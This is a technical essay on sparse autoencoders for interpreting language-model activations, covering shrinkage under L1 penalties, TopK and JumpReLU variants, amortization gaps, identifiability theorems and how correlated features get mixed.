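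Gradient descent on the lasso keeps stepping past exactly 0, whereas a sparse autoencoder's latent is exactly 0 whenever its pre-activation is negative. O'Neill and colleagues ran a sparse-coding algorithm on GPT-2 activations with an L1 penalty and 100 gradient-based steps per batch. Most of the resulting values were tiny, but none were exactly zero. After discarding everything below 0.00001, they reported an L0 of about 18.6.

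The flat stretch below zero can also leave latents dead. If a latent's pre-activation is negative on every input, it never fires and no gradient reaches its weights, so training can't revive it. Gao and colleagues, who count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing, found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. To reduce this, they initialized each encoder row to equal the matching decoder column and added a loss term that trains some of the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations, only 7% of latents were dead.

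The penalty strength $\lambda$ matters more for interpretability than dead latents do. Researchers at Conjecture generated activations from twice as many features as dimensions, with some features more common than others and random correlations between when they fired. They measured recovery by averaging each true feature's cosine similarity with the closest dictionary direction. The SAE recovered the features well when $\lambda$ was between about 0.03 and 0.3. With a weaker penalty, it could still reconstruct the activations accurately using the wrong directions, so low reconstruction error doesn't prove that the dictionary is right. Larger dictionaries needed stronger penalties.

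This result was encouraging and surprised the researchers a little. But correlations drawn from a random matrix lack the systematic patterns of real concepts, such as "dog" always implying "animal". When they trained SAEs on a small language model, the results differed enough from those on the toy data that the researchers called for further experiments.

### Shrinkage

The first latent in the worked example had a value of 1.8 although the activation extended 2 units in its direction. Suppose that one feature is present with strength $m$, that the dictionary contains its exact direction, and that the latent takes the value $a$. The loss is

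$$(m - a)^2 + \lambda a$$

Its slope, $-2(m-a) + \lambda$, is zero at $a = m - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the best value for a feature of strength 2 is 1.8, even though 2 would give a perfect reconstruction. If $m$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best value is 0. This is the lasso's soft thresholding again, with a threshold of $\lambda/2$ instead of $\lambda$ because the squared error here has no factor of one half.

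Every feature loses the same absolute amount, so weak features lose proportionally more. If the loss is 0.2, a strength of 2 falls by 10% to 1.8, and a strength of 0.4 falls by half to 0.2. Gao and colleagues mention a fix by Wright and Sharkey, who fine-tuned one scaling factor per latent after training. But a factor of 1.11, which restores 1.8 to 2, raises 0.2 only to 0.22.

Directional overlap changes the amount. If two features are active together and their directions have cosine similarity $c$, the best code takes

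$$\frac{\lambda}{2(1+c)}$$

off each, provided both stay active. With $\lambda = 0.4$ this is 0.125 when $c = 0.6$, and 0.4 when $c = -0.5$. The same true strength of 2 can therefore appear as 1.875, 1.8 or 1.6, depending on which other feature is present. Someone who compares a latent's value across two texts may be partly measuring its company.

Gao and colleagues tested whether trained SAEs shrink their activation values. They froze the decoder and the list of active latents for each input, then searched for the values of those latents that would reconstruct the input best. The values tended to go up in SAEs with an L1 penalty, as the derivation predicts, but not in SAEs without one. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two kinds, so the L1 SAEs must also have had worse dictionaries or worse choices of which latents to activate.

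### Separating selection from size

An L1 penalty is meant to keep the number of active latents low, but it penalizes the size of their activations, which shrinks them. Several later designs avoid this shrinkage by penalizing something else.

Gated SAEs, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, compute two numbers for each latent. A gate score determines whether the latent is active, and a separate magnitude determines its value if it is. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate score. In the example, the gate scores could be the old pre-activations of 1.8, −0.1 and −1.48, so only the first latent would be active, and its unpenalized magnitude could be 2.

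JumpReLU SAEs, from the same research group, replace the ReLU with a function that has a jump:

$$J_\theta(h) = \begin{cases} h & \text{if } h > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With no bias and a threshold $\theta = 0.2$, the dot products 2, 0.1 and −1.28 become $(2, 0, 0)$. A ReLU with a bias of −0.2 switches off the same latents but also reduces the remaining one from 2 to 1.8. Training learns a separate threshold for each latent and uses an L0 penalty, which adds the same amount to the loss whether an active latent's value is 0.3 or 30. A small change in $\theta$ usually has no effect on the output, so the true gradient for $\theta$ is usually zero and training has to use an approximate one.

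A TopK SAE minimizes squared error without a sparsity penalty. For each input, it keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed this method in 2013, and Gao and colleagues scaled it up to GPT-4. Researchers can set L0 directly by choosing $k$, whereas with an L1 SAE they have to adjust $\lambda$ by trial and error to reach the sparsity they want. However, some inputs contain more features than others, and Gao and colleagues say that using exactly $k$ latents for every token is probably not the best choice.

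BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a whole training batch rather than for each input. Suppose three inputs have positive pre-activations $(2, 0.1)$, $(1.5, 1.2)$ and $(0.3, 0.2)$, and the limit is one active latent per input, or three for the batch. TopK keeps 2, 1.5 and 0.3. BatchTopK keeps the three largest values in the batch, which are 2, 1.5 and 1.2, so the second input gets two active latents and the third gets none. After training, a fixed threshold estimated from the data replaces the batch limit, because otherwise whether a latent fired on one text would depend on the other texts in the batch.

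| Design | What the researcher sets | When a latent is active | Active latents per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Penalty on size | Pre-activation above 0 | Varies |
| Gated | Penalty on gate scores | Gate score above 0 | Varies |
| JumpReLU | Penalty on the count | Pre-activation above the latent's learned threshold | Varies |
| TopK | Count per input | Among the $k$ largest for that input | At most $k$ |
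| BatchTopK | Average count over a batch | Among the largest in the batch, later above a fixed threshold | Varies |

Gao and colleagues found that, at equal sparsity and with 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU and an early relative of JumpReLU, and about as well as Gated. TopK latents also had fewer spurious activations. When the researchers described latents by short token patterns, the patterns matched over 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK as for ReLU, with only slightly lower precision.

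Better reconstruction at a given L0 doesn't guarantee better features. Gao and colleagues point out that an enormous SAE with $k = 1$ could have a latent for nearly every possible activation, so it would reconstruct perfectly but reveal no structure. An SAE can also score well while losing a lot of information. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from the 16-million-latent SAE, the usual measure of preserved performance was 98.2%, but the resulting language model was only as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

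Several of these designs were still in research use in 2026, and none had clearly replaced the others. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., March 2026) compared ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang et al., September 2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and models from the Qwen and Gemma families, and listed BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the main alternatives. Other variants change the dictionary instead. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

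When latents compete, as they do in a TopK SAE, one can turn off because others have become more active, even if the evidence for its own concept hasn't changed. In the TopK experiments from September, Huang, Jiang and colleagues paraphrased texts and counted how often a latent that was active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. Latents that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs stayed active 64.5% of the time on average at $k = 32$, 59.1% at $k = 64$ and 49.7% at $k = 128$. Most of those that turned off had been only just above the activation cutoff. Of the latents closest to it, 94.1% turned off, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. A larger $k$ also improved the reconstruction, so an SAE can get better at its training objective while its latents fire less consistently across paraphrases. Some rare latents may represent exact wordings, which a paraphrase should turn off, but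 that wouldn't explain why $k$ matters so much.

### What a single pass cannot do

The encoder in all these designs is one layer of weights followed by a rule for which values to keep. It is an amortized solver, which means that training produces a single function that approximates the best code for any input, so each code doesn't have to be worked out separately. The difference between the encoder's code and the best one is called the amortization gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), closing this gap requires an encoder expressive enough to give the best code for every activation, and training good enough to find that function.

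The three colours from the first section, where each pair has an overlap of −1/2, show why a single layer isn't expressive enough. If the encoder rows equal the colour directions, pure red at strength 1 gives the pre-activations $(1, -1/2, -1/2)$, and the ReLU turns these into the correct code, $(1, 0, 0)$. Red and green together, both at strength 1, give the pre-activations $(1/2, 1/2, -1)$. The code is then $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$ instead of $(1, 1, 0)$, because each colour cancels half of the other's pre-activation. Doubling the encoder weights would correct the code for the mixture, but pure red would then get the code $(2, 0, 0)$.

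A solver can try a code, compute the part of the input that the code fails to reproduce, and adjust all the strengths together until the code fits the input. When at most two colours are present, only one mixture fits, and the solver can find it.

O'Neill and colleagues proved that this failure is general. Suppose there are $n$ features in $d$ dimensions, with $n > d$, and any two features can be active together. To encode each feature correctly when it is active alone, the encoder must give feature $i$ a pre-activation of 1 on its own latent and zero or less on every other, since the ReLU removes negative values. But pre-activations add when two features are active, so if feature $j$ had a negative pre-activation on latent $i$, it would pull latent $i$ below its correct value whenever both were active. Each feature's pre-activation on every other feature's latent must therefore be exactly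 zero. This makes the matrix of pre-activations the identity, which has rank $n$. An encoder with $d$-dimensional input can't produce a rank above $d$, so it can't encode all the features correctly.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out an encoder that recovers every sparse code exactly, but not one that is nearly right on most inputs. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier proofs that one-layer encoders can be this accurate when the codes come from a suitable random distribution. The size of the gap in practice has to be measured.

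The experiments used artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. The score was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each true feature with one latent and averages the absolute correlations between their values, so 1 is perfect. Among encoders trained directly on the true codes, one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder. The advantage grew slightly with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When each method also learned the dictionary, full sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the SAE. All features were independent, so these experiments don't show how correlation affects these differences.

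O'Neill and colleagues trained a plain SAE, an SAE with a hidden layer in its encoder, and an iterative solver on 768-dimensional GPT-2 activations, with 16,896 latents each. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each of 500 randomly chosen latents per method, and a second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which of about ten new examples would activate the latent. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was around 0.6 for the plain SAE and 0.83 for the SAE with the hidden layer. This is evidence against the worry that more powerful encoders would find unreadable features. However, the larger encoder also works in a single pass, and the iterative solver, which should have had the smallest amortization gap, scored no better than the plain SAE. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the solver's score to poor tuning and cannot yet explain the larger encoder's success.

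### New combinations of familiar concepts

An encoder learns from the combinations of features in its training data, and when features are correlated, that data contains only some of the possible combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the effect of this with artificial data. Whenever feature 1 was active in the training data, the other active features came from one half of the remaining features. In the test data, they came from the other half. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier on each method's codes to predict whether feature 1's strength was above 0.5.

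FISTA with the true dictionary served as an upper bound. FISTA is an accelerated version of the proximal gradient descent from the previous section. It classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly for every number of features from 50 to 10,000, so the activations contain enough information to classify them. A version that learned its own dictionary reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. The SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

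More training data did not help the SAEs much. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, the MCC of sparse coding with a learned dictionary rose from about 0.5 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 samples, and JumpReLU fell below 0.1.

An SAE may fail to find the right features because of its one-pass encoder or because of its dictionary. To test which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the SAEs' dictionaries and replaced their encoders with the iterative solver FISTA. In most cases the MCC stayed between 0.15 and 0.4, while sparse coding with its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. They conclude that SAEs fail mainly because their decoder directions are wrong, which even a perfect solver can't fix. With 5,000 features, a TopK SAE activated about the right number of latents, ten, but only 3% of them matched features that were present.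 Sparse coding also failed to learn a good dictionary at that size.

Their own results suggest that the encoder is still part of the problem. With 100 features, the TopK dictionary was close to the truth (an average cosine similarity of 0.93), and FISTA scored 0.87 with it on the new combinations, about twice the score at which TopK SAEs with their own encoders levelled off in the test with more data. The encoder's single pass therefore seems to have made poor use of a good dictionary here. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs may also have had too weak a penalty. Their coefficient was 0.0001, and in some experiments they activated about 90% of all features. Recovery depended heavily on $\lambda$ in Conjecture's toy data, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

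The differences were much smaller on a real language model. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers for eight text-sorting tasks on activations from Gemma-2-2B. The average accuracy was 95.8% with sparse coding, 94.6% with a TopK SAE and 95.6% with the raw activations. These tasks did not hold back any combinations of concepts from training, and no public benchmark for language models does, so the failure on new combinations has been shown only on artificial data.

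## When can a sparse method recover the true features?

A sparse autoencoder has to learn the feature directions and also estimate, for each activation, which features are present and how strongly. The second task has its own limits, which are easier to see when the correct directions are already known.

### Reading a known dictionary

Even with the right dictionary, an activation can have more than one sparse code. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The activation $(1.4, 1.4)$ is 1.4 units of each of the first two, or 1 unit of each of the last two. Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly with two non-zero entries, so their L0 penalties are equal. The L1 penalty is lower for the second code (2 against 2.8), so minimizing it selects that code regardless of which features produced the activation.

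If two different codes, each with at most $k$ non-zero entries, give the same activation, then their difference has at most $2k$ non-zero entries and gives the zero vector. Some set of $2k$ or fewer directions must therefore be linearly dependent. The size of the smallest dependent set is called the spark of the dictionary. A code with fewer than spark/2 non-zero entries is therefore the sparsest one for its activation (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009, *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*). In the plane, any three directions are dependent, so this result covers only activations with a single feature.

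Finding the spark means searching through sets of directions, which is hopeless for a large dictionary. The coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions, is much easier to compute and gives a lower bound on the spark. Take $s$ directions of length 1 and write their dot products in a matrix. The diagonal entries are 1 and the others are at most $\mu$ in absolute value. If $(s-1)\mu < 1$, each diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its row, which makes the matrix invertible and the directions independent. A dependent set therefore needs at least $1 + 1/\mu$ directions, and $k$ active features have a unique sparsest code whenever

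$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

*Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) showed that below this limit, the code with the smallest L1 norm is also the sparsest code, so solving a convex problem gives the same answer as the search over subsets.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes an artificial test with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. At these sizes, the Welch bound, the floor on coherence from the first section, is 0.035. If a dictionary reached this bound, the guarantee would cover $k < 14.7$, or at most 14 active features. At $\mu = 0.15$, the guarantee covers at most 3 active features. SynthSAEBench also has 16,384 features, with 34 active on average, so the guarantee wouldn't apply to a typical sample even with the best possible arrangement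 of directions.

The bound also ignores the fact that most SAEs don't allow negative strengths. The three colours have a coherence of 1/2, so the bound guarantees recovery of only one colour at a time. Yet when strengths can't be negative, a mixture of two colours can't be produced by any other code that uses at most two colours. If negative strengths were allowed, red and green, each at strength 1, would land on the same point as blue at strength −1, so the mixture could also be coded as blue alone.

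### Worst cases and typical cases

The coherence bound is pessimistic because it has to hold for every set of $k$ features at every combination of strengths, and because it describes the whole dictionary by the pair of directions that overlaps most. Tropp, in *Greed is Good*, replaced that pair's overlap with a cumulative coherence $\mu_1(k)$, the largest total overlap between one direction and any $k$ others. L1 minimization and a greedy method that picks one direction at a time both succeed on every input with $k$ active features if $\mu_1(k-1) + \mu_1(k) < 1$. This is still a worst-case condition, but it is less sensitive to a single pair with high overlap. Suppose one pair of directions overlaps by 0.3 and every other pair by 0.01. The coherence bound guarantees recovery with up to 2 active features, while Tropp's condition guarantees it with up to 21.

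For a random dictionary, a worst-case guarantee can be far weaker than what typically holds. If the entries of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions are drawn at random from a normal distribution, any 768 of the directions are independent with probability 1. A code with up to 384 active features is then the unique sparsest one, by the argument of Bruckstein and colleagues. But the most overlapping of the 134 million pairs has an overlap of about 0.2, and at that coherence the bound guarantees uniqueness for only 2 active features.

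A unique code is only useful if we can find it. For random dictionaries, L1 minimization finds the code with high probability once the number of dimensions exceeds a modest multiple of $k \ln(n/k)$, where $n$ is the number of features and $k$ is the number that are active. With 34 active features out of 16,384, $k \ln(n/k)$ is about 210, so even three times that number is less than 768 dimensions.

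I would be careful about extending optimistic results for random dictionaries to trained networks. In a random dictionary, how much two directions overlap is unrelated to whether their features fire together. A trained network may give overlapping directions to related concepts, which also tend to occur together. If so, the hard-to-recover sets of features that a worst-case bound must allow for may be common.

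All of these results also assume that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, derived conditions under which a trained classifier would have activations of this form. In one of their models, the correct label depends on the true features only through a smaller set of $n'$ linear measurements. The part of the optimal representation that affects the labels is linear in the features, and a sparse method can in principle recover the features, if three conditions hold: at most $k$ features are active, the spark of the measurement matrix exceeds $2k$, and the network's layer has at least $n'$ dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the optimal representation is generally nonlinear. Zhou and Klindt set $n' = 8$ and trained networks whose layer had 2 to 10 dimensions. With fewer than 8, a nonlinear encoder matched the true label probabilities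 better than a linear one. With 8 or more, both matched them almost perfectly.

So a network can have more features than dimensions without losing linearity, but only if its task doesn't need all of them separately. Nobody knows $n'$ for a large language model.

### Learning the dictionary from data

When the dictionary is unknown, even a perfect reconstruction may not settle what the features are. A dictionary is identifiable if any other sparse description that fits the data equally well is the same one with its features in a different order. (Some definitions also allow a feature and its strength to change sign together.)

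A sparse method can recover the true features because they appear in different combinations. Suppose that each text has exactly two active features. Texts about tennis and England give activations in the plane spanned by the tennis and England directions, and texts about tennis and a decisive victory give activations in another plane. The two planes meet in a line, which is the tennis direction. But if tennis never appeared without England, the activations for all tennis texts would lie in the same plane, and there would be no second plane to identify the tennis direction.

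Reconstruction error and L0 can't identify the directions of two features that always fire together, even if their strengths vary from text to text. Suppose the true directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The directions $(0.8, -0.6)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ fit every activation just as well. For example, they reconstruct the activation $(2, 1)$ with strengths of about 7.9 and 7.1. Both pairs of directions use two positive strengths for each activation, so neither reconstruction error nor L0 favours the true pair.

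An L1 penalty does favour them over this alternative, since $2 + 1$ is much less than $7.9 + 7.1$. In general it prefers the narrowest pair of directions that encloses the data. If neither strength is ever more than twice the other, that pair points along $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, and both directions are mixtures. The penalty finds the true pair only if each feature is sometimes nearly absent while the other is strong, in which case the features barely qualify as always firing together. And if the ratio of $s$ to $t$ never changes, all the activations lie on one line, and no method can get two directions out of it. (When the strengths do vary, a method could assume that they vary independently and use that to separate the features, but then independence would be doing the work, not sparsity.)

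Recovering the true features requires variety in the data, which theorists call richness. In the strictest version, from Peng and colleagues, every set of $K$ features must occur together, and their strengths must vary enough that the activations don't all fall into a few lower-dimensional slices. With 16,384 features and 34 active at a time, there are more than $10^{104}$ such sets, so no training corpus could contain them all. Many are also impossible, such as those that include "dog" without "animal".

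Given this much variety, Peng and colleagues prove a uniqueness result. Suppose the true dictionary has $M$ features, at most $K$ of them active per input, and its directions are distinct enough for sparse codes to be unique. If another such dictionary describes every input exactly with fewer than $M$ features, it needs at least $2K$ active features on some inputs. Combining features to shrink the dictionary therefore at least doubles the number of active features on those inputs. If the other dictionary has exactly $M$ features and never needs more than $K$ at a time, it must be the true dictionary. No dictionary of any size can describe every input exactly while always using fewer than $K$ active features.

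Even if the true features are identifiable from the data, training may fail to find them. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) notes that SAE training algorithms often lack rigorous guarantees.

### Why recent theorems disagree

Recent theoretical results on SAEs seem to contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derive the code that an optimal SAE would give each activation. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (2026) analyses which directions the training objective favours. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, look for conditions under which two training runs must agree. Peng and colleagues consider dictionaries too small to hold every feature.

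| Work | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Each feature is absent with probability $S$; one-layer encoder | The optimal SAE weakens or loses features unless $S$ is close to 1 |
| *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes* | Activations are non-negative sums of feature directions; latents respond above a threshold | The objective favours the true features only under special conditions |
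| Nelson and colleagues | Low reconstruction error; varied combinations; limited overlap among the latents in use | Two SAEs learn nearly the same dictionary and codes |
| Peng and colleagues | No feature always accompanies another; $K$ is known; the loss is near the optimum | The dictionary contains the most common features, and more of them as it grows |

The rows of Cui and colleagues' optimal encoder are the feature directions, so each pre-activation is the dot product of the input with one direction. In the earlier three-colour example, this encoder halves red and green when both are present at strength 1. If green is present at only 0.4, the pre-activations are 0.8 for red and $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$ for green, and the ReLU turns the negative value into 0. Cui and colleagues call the reduction of red "feature shrinking" and the loss of green "feature vanishing". The shrinkage comes from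 overlap between directions, so it would occur even without an L1 penalty. As $S$ approaches 1, features almost never occur together, so the encoder recovers them.

Even when very few features are active, interference between them can prevent exact recovery. In the example with 34 active features out of 16,384, the average $S$ is 99.8%, yet each active feature still has 33 others interfering with it. If the directions are random and every active feature has strength 1, the interference on a dot product is typically about 0.2. With a cutoff at 0.75, the encoder would miss about 4 of the 34 active features and wrongly mark about 3 of the 16,350 absent ones as active. That would be good enough for many purposes, but a feature with a true strength of 0.3 would be too weak to distinguish from the interference.

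Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the reconstruction error to activation dimensions that mix many features. They report that this makes latents more monosemantic and interpretable in language and vision models. In practice, they have to guess which dimensions are mixed from measures such as variance.

*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that the global minima of the training objective recover the true features under certain conditions on sparsity, the number of latents and the activation function. In the model used in *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes*, however, the objective can reward merging two features or splitting one, even with unlimited data and regardless of the encoder. Other failures arise in sequence, because each latent changes what is left for later ones to explain. I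 don't think these results conflict. Whether the best solution is the true one depends on how features occur together, and the theorems allow different patterns of co-occurrence.

*Feature Recovery* distinguishes recovering a feature's direction from recovering when it fires. In general, neither implies the other, but they coincide in special cases, such as when a single feature dominates each event that a latent responds to.

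An identity that Peng and colleagues use shows how a latent can fire on the right inputs but have the wrong direction. Let "animal" have direction $(1, 0)$ and "dog" $(0, 1)$, and let "animal" be active whenever "dog" is. A text with both at strength 1 has the activation $(1, 1)$. An SAE can also write this as 2 units of $(1, 0)$ plus 1 unit of $(-1, 1)$. It can do the same for every text, and both latents then fire on exactly the right inputs, but the direction of the "dog" latent is now "dog minus animal". The latent would pass the naming and firing tests, but adding its direction to an activation to strengthen "dog" would also subtract "animal".

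### When two training runs must agree

Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and the same codes. They don't assume that true features exist. Identifiability is a weaker property than recovering the true features, since two runs can produce the same wrong result, but researchers can check it on a real model.

Their impossibility theorem relies on a dictionary much like the four directions in the plane at the start of this section, where two different pairs of directions can describe the same point. Two SAEs could therefore share that dictionary and reconstruct equally well, but still activate different latents.

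To rule this out they adapt the restricted isometry property, which requires

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse code $z$, where $D$ is the dictionary. A small $\delta$ means that no sparse combination of directions nearly cancels out. For two directions with cosine similarity 0.6, the code $(1, -1)$ has a squared length of 2 but produces a vector with a squared length of only 0.8, so $\delta$ is at least 0.6. Checking every combination is impossible for a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues therefore impose the condition only on the latents that are active in either of two observed inputs. That is enough to stop two competing codes for the same activation from differing much.

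Their richness assumption is also milder than the one in Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem. For any latent, there must be a chance of drawing two inputs that share only that latent, like the two planes that meet only in the tennis direction, so no two latents can always occur together. If the latents' strengths also vary enough within each combination, the differences between the two SAEs go to zero as their reconstruction error does. While translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about varying strengths was too weak and replaced it.

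Three changes to a TopK SAE together made its latents more consistent across runs on artificial data: allowing negative latent values, penalizing violations of the isometry condition, and giving the encoder five steps instead of one. The data had 4,096 true directions in 768 dimensions. When those directions were random, the average cosine similarity between matched latents from different runs rose from 0.61 for the plain SAE to 0.999 with all three changes. When the directions came in clusters, so that some overlapped heavily, it rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

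Part of this gain came from allowing negative values. The artificial features could take negative strengths, which a plain TopK SAE can only represent by using two latents per feature. That change alone brought the similarity to 0.94 for random directions. The features had independent strengths, so the experiment tested overlapping directions but not correlated firing.

On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the full method lowered the reconstruction error from 0.166 to 0.148, but the similarity between runs fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.80. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization is the main remaining obstacle. The theorem is of little use at these error levels, because its guarantee is tight only when the error is close to zero.

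### Do larger dictionaries recover more true features?

Real SAEs may be too small for all the features in a language model. A dictionary with fewer latents than features might fill up with mixtures that have nothing to do with the true features, but Peng and colleagues prove that it needn't. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these probabilities for all features outside the $m$ most common. A near-optimal dictionary of size $m$ recovers both the direction and the firing pattern of every feature with

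$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or on the total number of features. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ falls and rarer features pass the test. The theorem tolerates correlation as long as, for every pair of features, each is sometimes active without the other. A version for hierarchies, where a parent is active whenever one of its children is, guarantees the firing patterns but not the directions, because of the "dog minus animal" ambiguity.

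The guarantee covers few features. If the probability of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $1/i^2$, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of $m$, so a dictionary 32 times larger is guaranteed to recover about 5.7 times as many features. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs did much better than this in simulations. I think a more serious limitation is that the guarantee requires the loss to stay within a constant factor of the best possible loss. As a dictionary grows, the best possible loss falls towards zero, but an encoder that can't compute the best codes may leave an error that doesn't shrink with it.

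The theorem implies predictions that can be tested without knowing the true features. Peng and colleagues tested them on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on embeddings of 90 million texts, and raised $k$ from 32 for the smallest SAEs to 128 for the largest.

If small SAEs contain true features, larger ones should contain the same features. Peng and colleagues paired latents one-to-one and counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity between their directions was at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger SAEs. Matching latents by the correlation between their activations instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. Common latents were more likely to persist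 than rare ones, as the theorem predicts.

SAEs trained on different data should also share the features that are common in both data sets. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on five data sets, and between 26% and 59% of directions had a match in another SAE, depending on the pair. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. At most 15% of its directions matched, and the median was 1%, so similar data alone doesn't explain the overlap between SAEs.

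Earlier work had found that a broad latent in a small SAE often splits into narrower ones in a larger SAE. The theorem's most surprising prediction is that the broad latent will come back once the dictionary has room for a parent feature as well as its children. Peng and colleagues tested this with labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. For each label, they chose the latent and cutoff that best predicted it, then measured the F1 score on held-out examples. Average scores at every level of the hierarchies were highest in the SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents.

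The return is clearest for the prefix "a". For each two-letter prefix, the table gives the share of texts with that prefix on which the best latent for "a" fired, in three SAEs trained on Gemini embeddings.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each taken over part of the "a" direction, which is a form of feature absorption. Peng and colleagues call these mixed directions molecules and the true features atoms. In the largest SAE, the "a" latent again covered nearly the whole family, and the individual two-letter prefixes also had their own latents.

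But the higher $k$ of the largest SAE, rather than its size, may have brought it back. The SAE with 2,048 latents had $k = 32$, while the largest had $k = 128$. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same $k$ as the largest, the dip disappeared. They conclude that overly tight sparsity may be the main cause of this kind of splitting. If so, choosing the right number of active latents matters at least as much as adding more latents, and nobody knows the right number in advance for a real model. This problem is less of a concern for the 4,096-latent comparison, because Peng and colleagues reproduced its results with $k = 128$ throughout.

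Most of this evidence concerns stability. True features should be stable, but mixtures of them could be too. If two concepts occur together in every corpus, SAEs of every size may learn the same combined direction on every data set. The labelled hierarchies test recovery more directly, though they cover only concepts that someone thought to label. Agreement across models was also lower. The largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs shared about 11,000 latents, roughly 8% of each dictionary, at an activation correlation of 0.7.

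Peng and colleagues used only embedding models, and suggest testing the internal activations of language models next. An embedding summarizes a whole text, whereas most SAEs for language models work on one token at a time, so which features fire together and which values of $k$ are appropriate may differ.

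## What does a sparse autoencoder learn when features fire together?

When two features often fire together, an SAE can sometimes lower its training loss by mixing them. This happens when it has too few latents to give each feature its own, when it is allowed too few active latents per input, or when one feature never appears without the other. A remedy for one of these causes can make another worse. Most of the experiments below use orthogonal feature directions, so the mixing in them must come from how the features fire, not from overlap between their directions.

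### Too few latents

Suppose "animal" has direction $a_1$ and "dog" has direction $a_2$, both of length 1 and at right angles. "Animal" is present alone on 30% of inputs, both are present on 10%, and the rest contain neither. Each feature has strength 1 when present. An SAE with one latent can't represent both features, so the best latent for interpretability would represent "animal" and ignore "dog".

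Let the latent use the same unit vector $w$ in its encoder and decoder, with no biases. Its value is $w \cdot x$, its reconstruction is $(w \cdot x)\,w$, and the squared error is $\|x\|^2 - (w \cdot x)^2$. The average error is therefore

$$0.5 - w^\top M w, \qquad M = 0.3\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 0.1\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.1\\0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

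where 0.5 is the average of $\|x\|^2$. The error is lowest when $w$ is the top eigenvector of $M$, which points along $a_1 + 0.3\,a_2$. With $w = a_1$ the average error is 0.10, and with the mixture it is 0.07. The mixture does slightly worse on inputs with only "animal" (an error of 0.08 instead of 0) but much better on inputs with both (0.45 instead of 1).

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this effect and calculated the loss for the same example. An L1 penalty hardly changes the result here, because the latent fires on the same 40% of inputs whether or not its direction contains some "dog". At $\lambda = 0.1$, the share of $a_2$ rises from 0.303 to 0.306. If the two features occur together on 30% of inputs and "animal" occurs alone on only 10%, the best direction is $a_1 + 0.85\,a_2$, nearly an even mixture.

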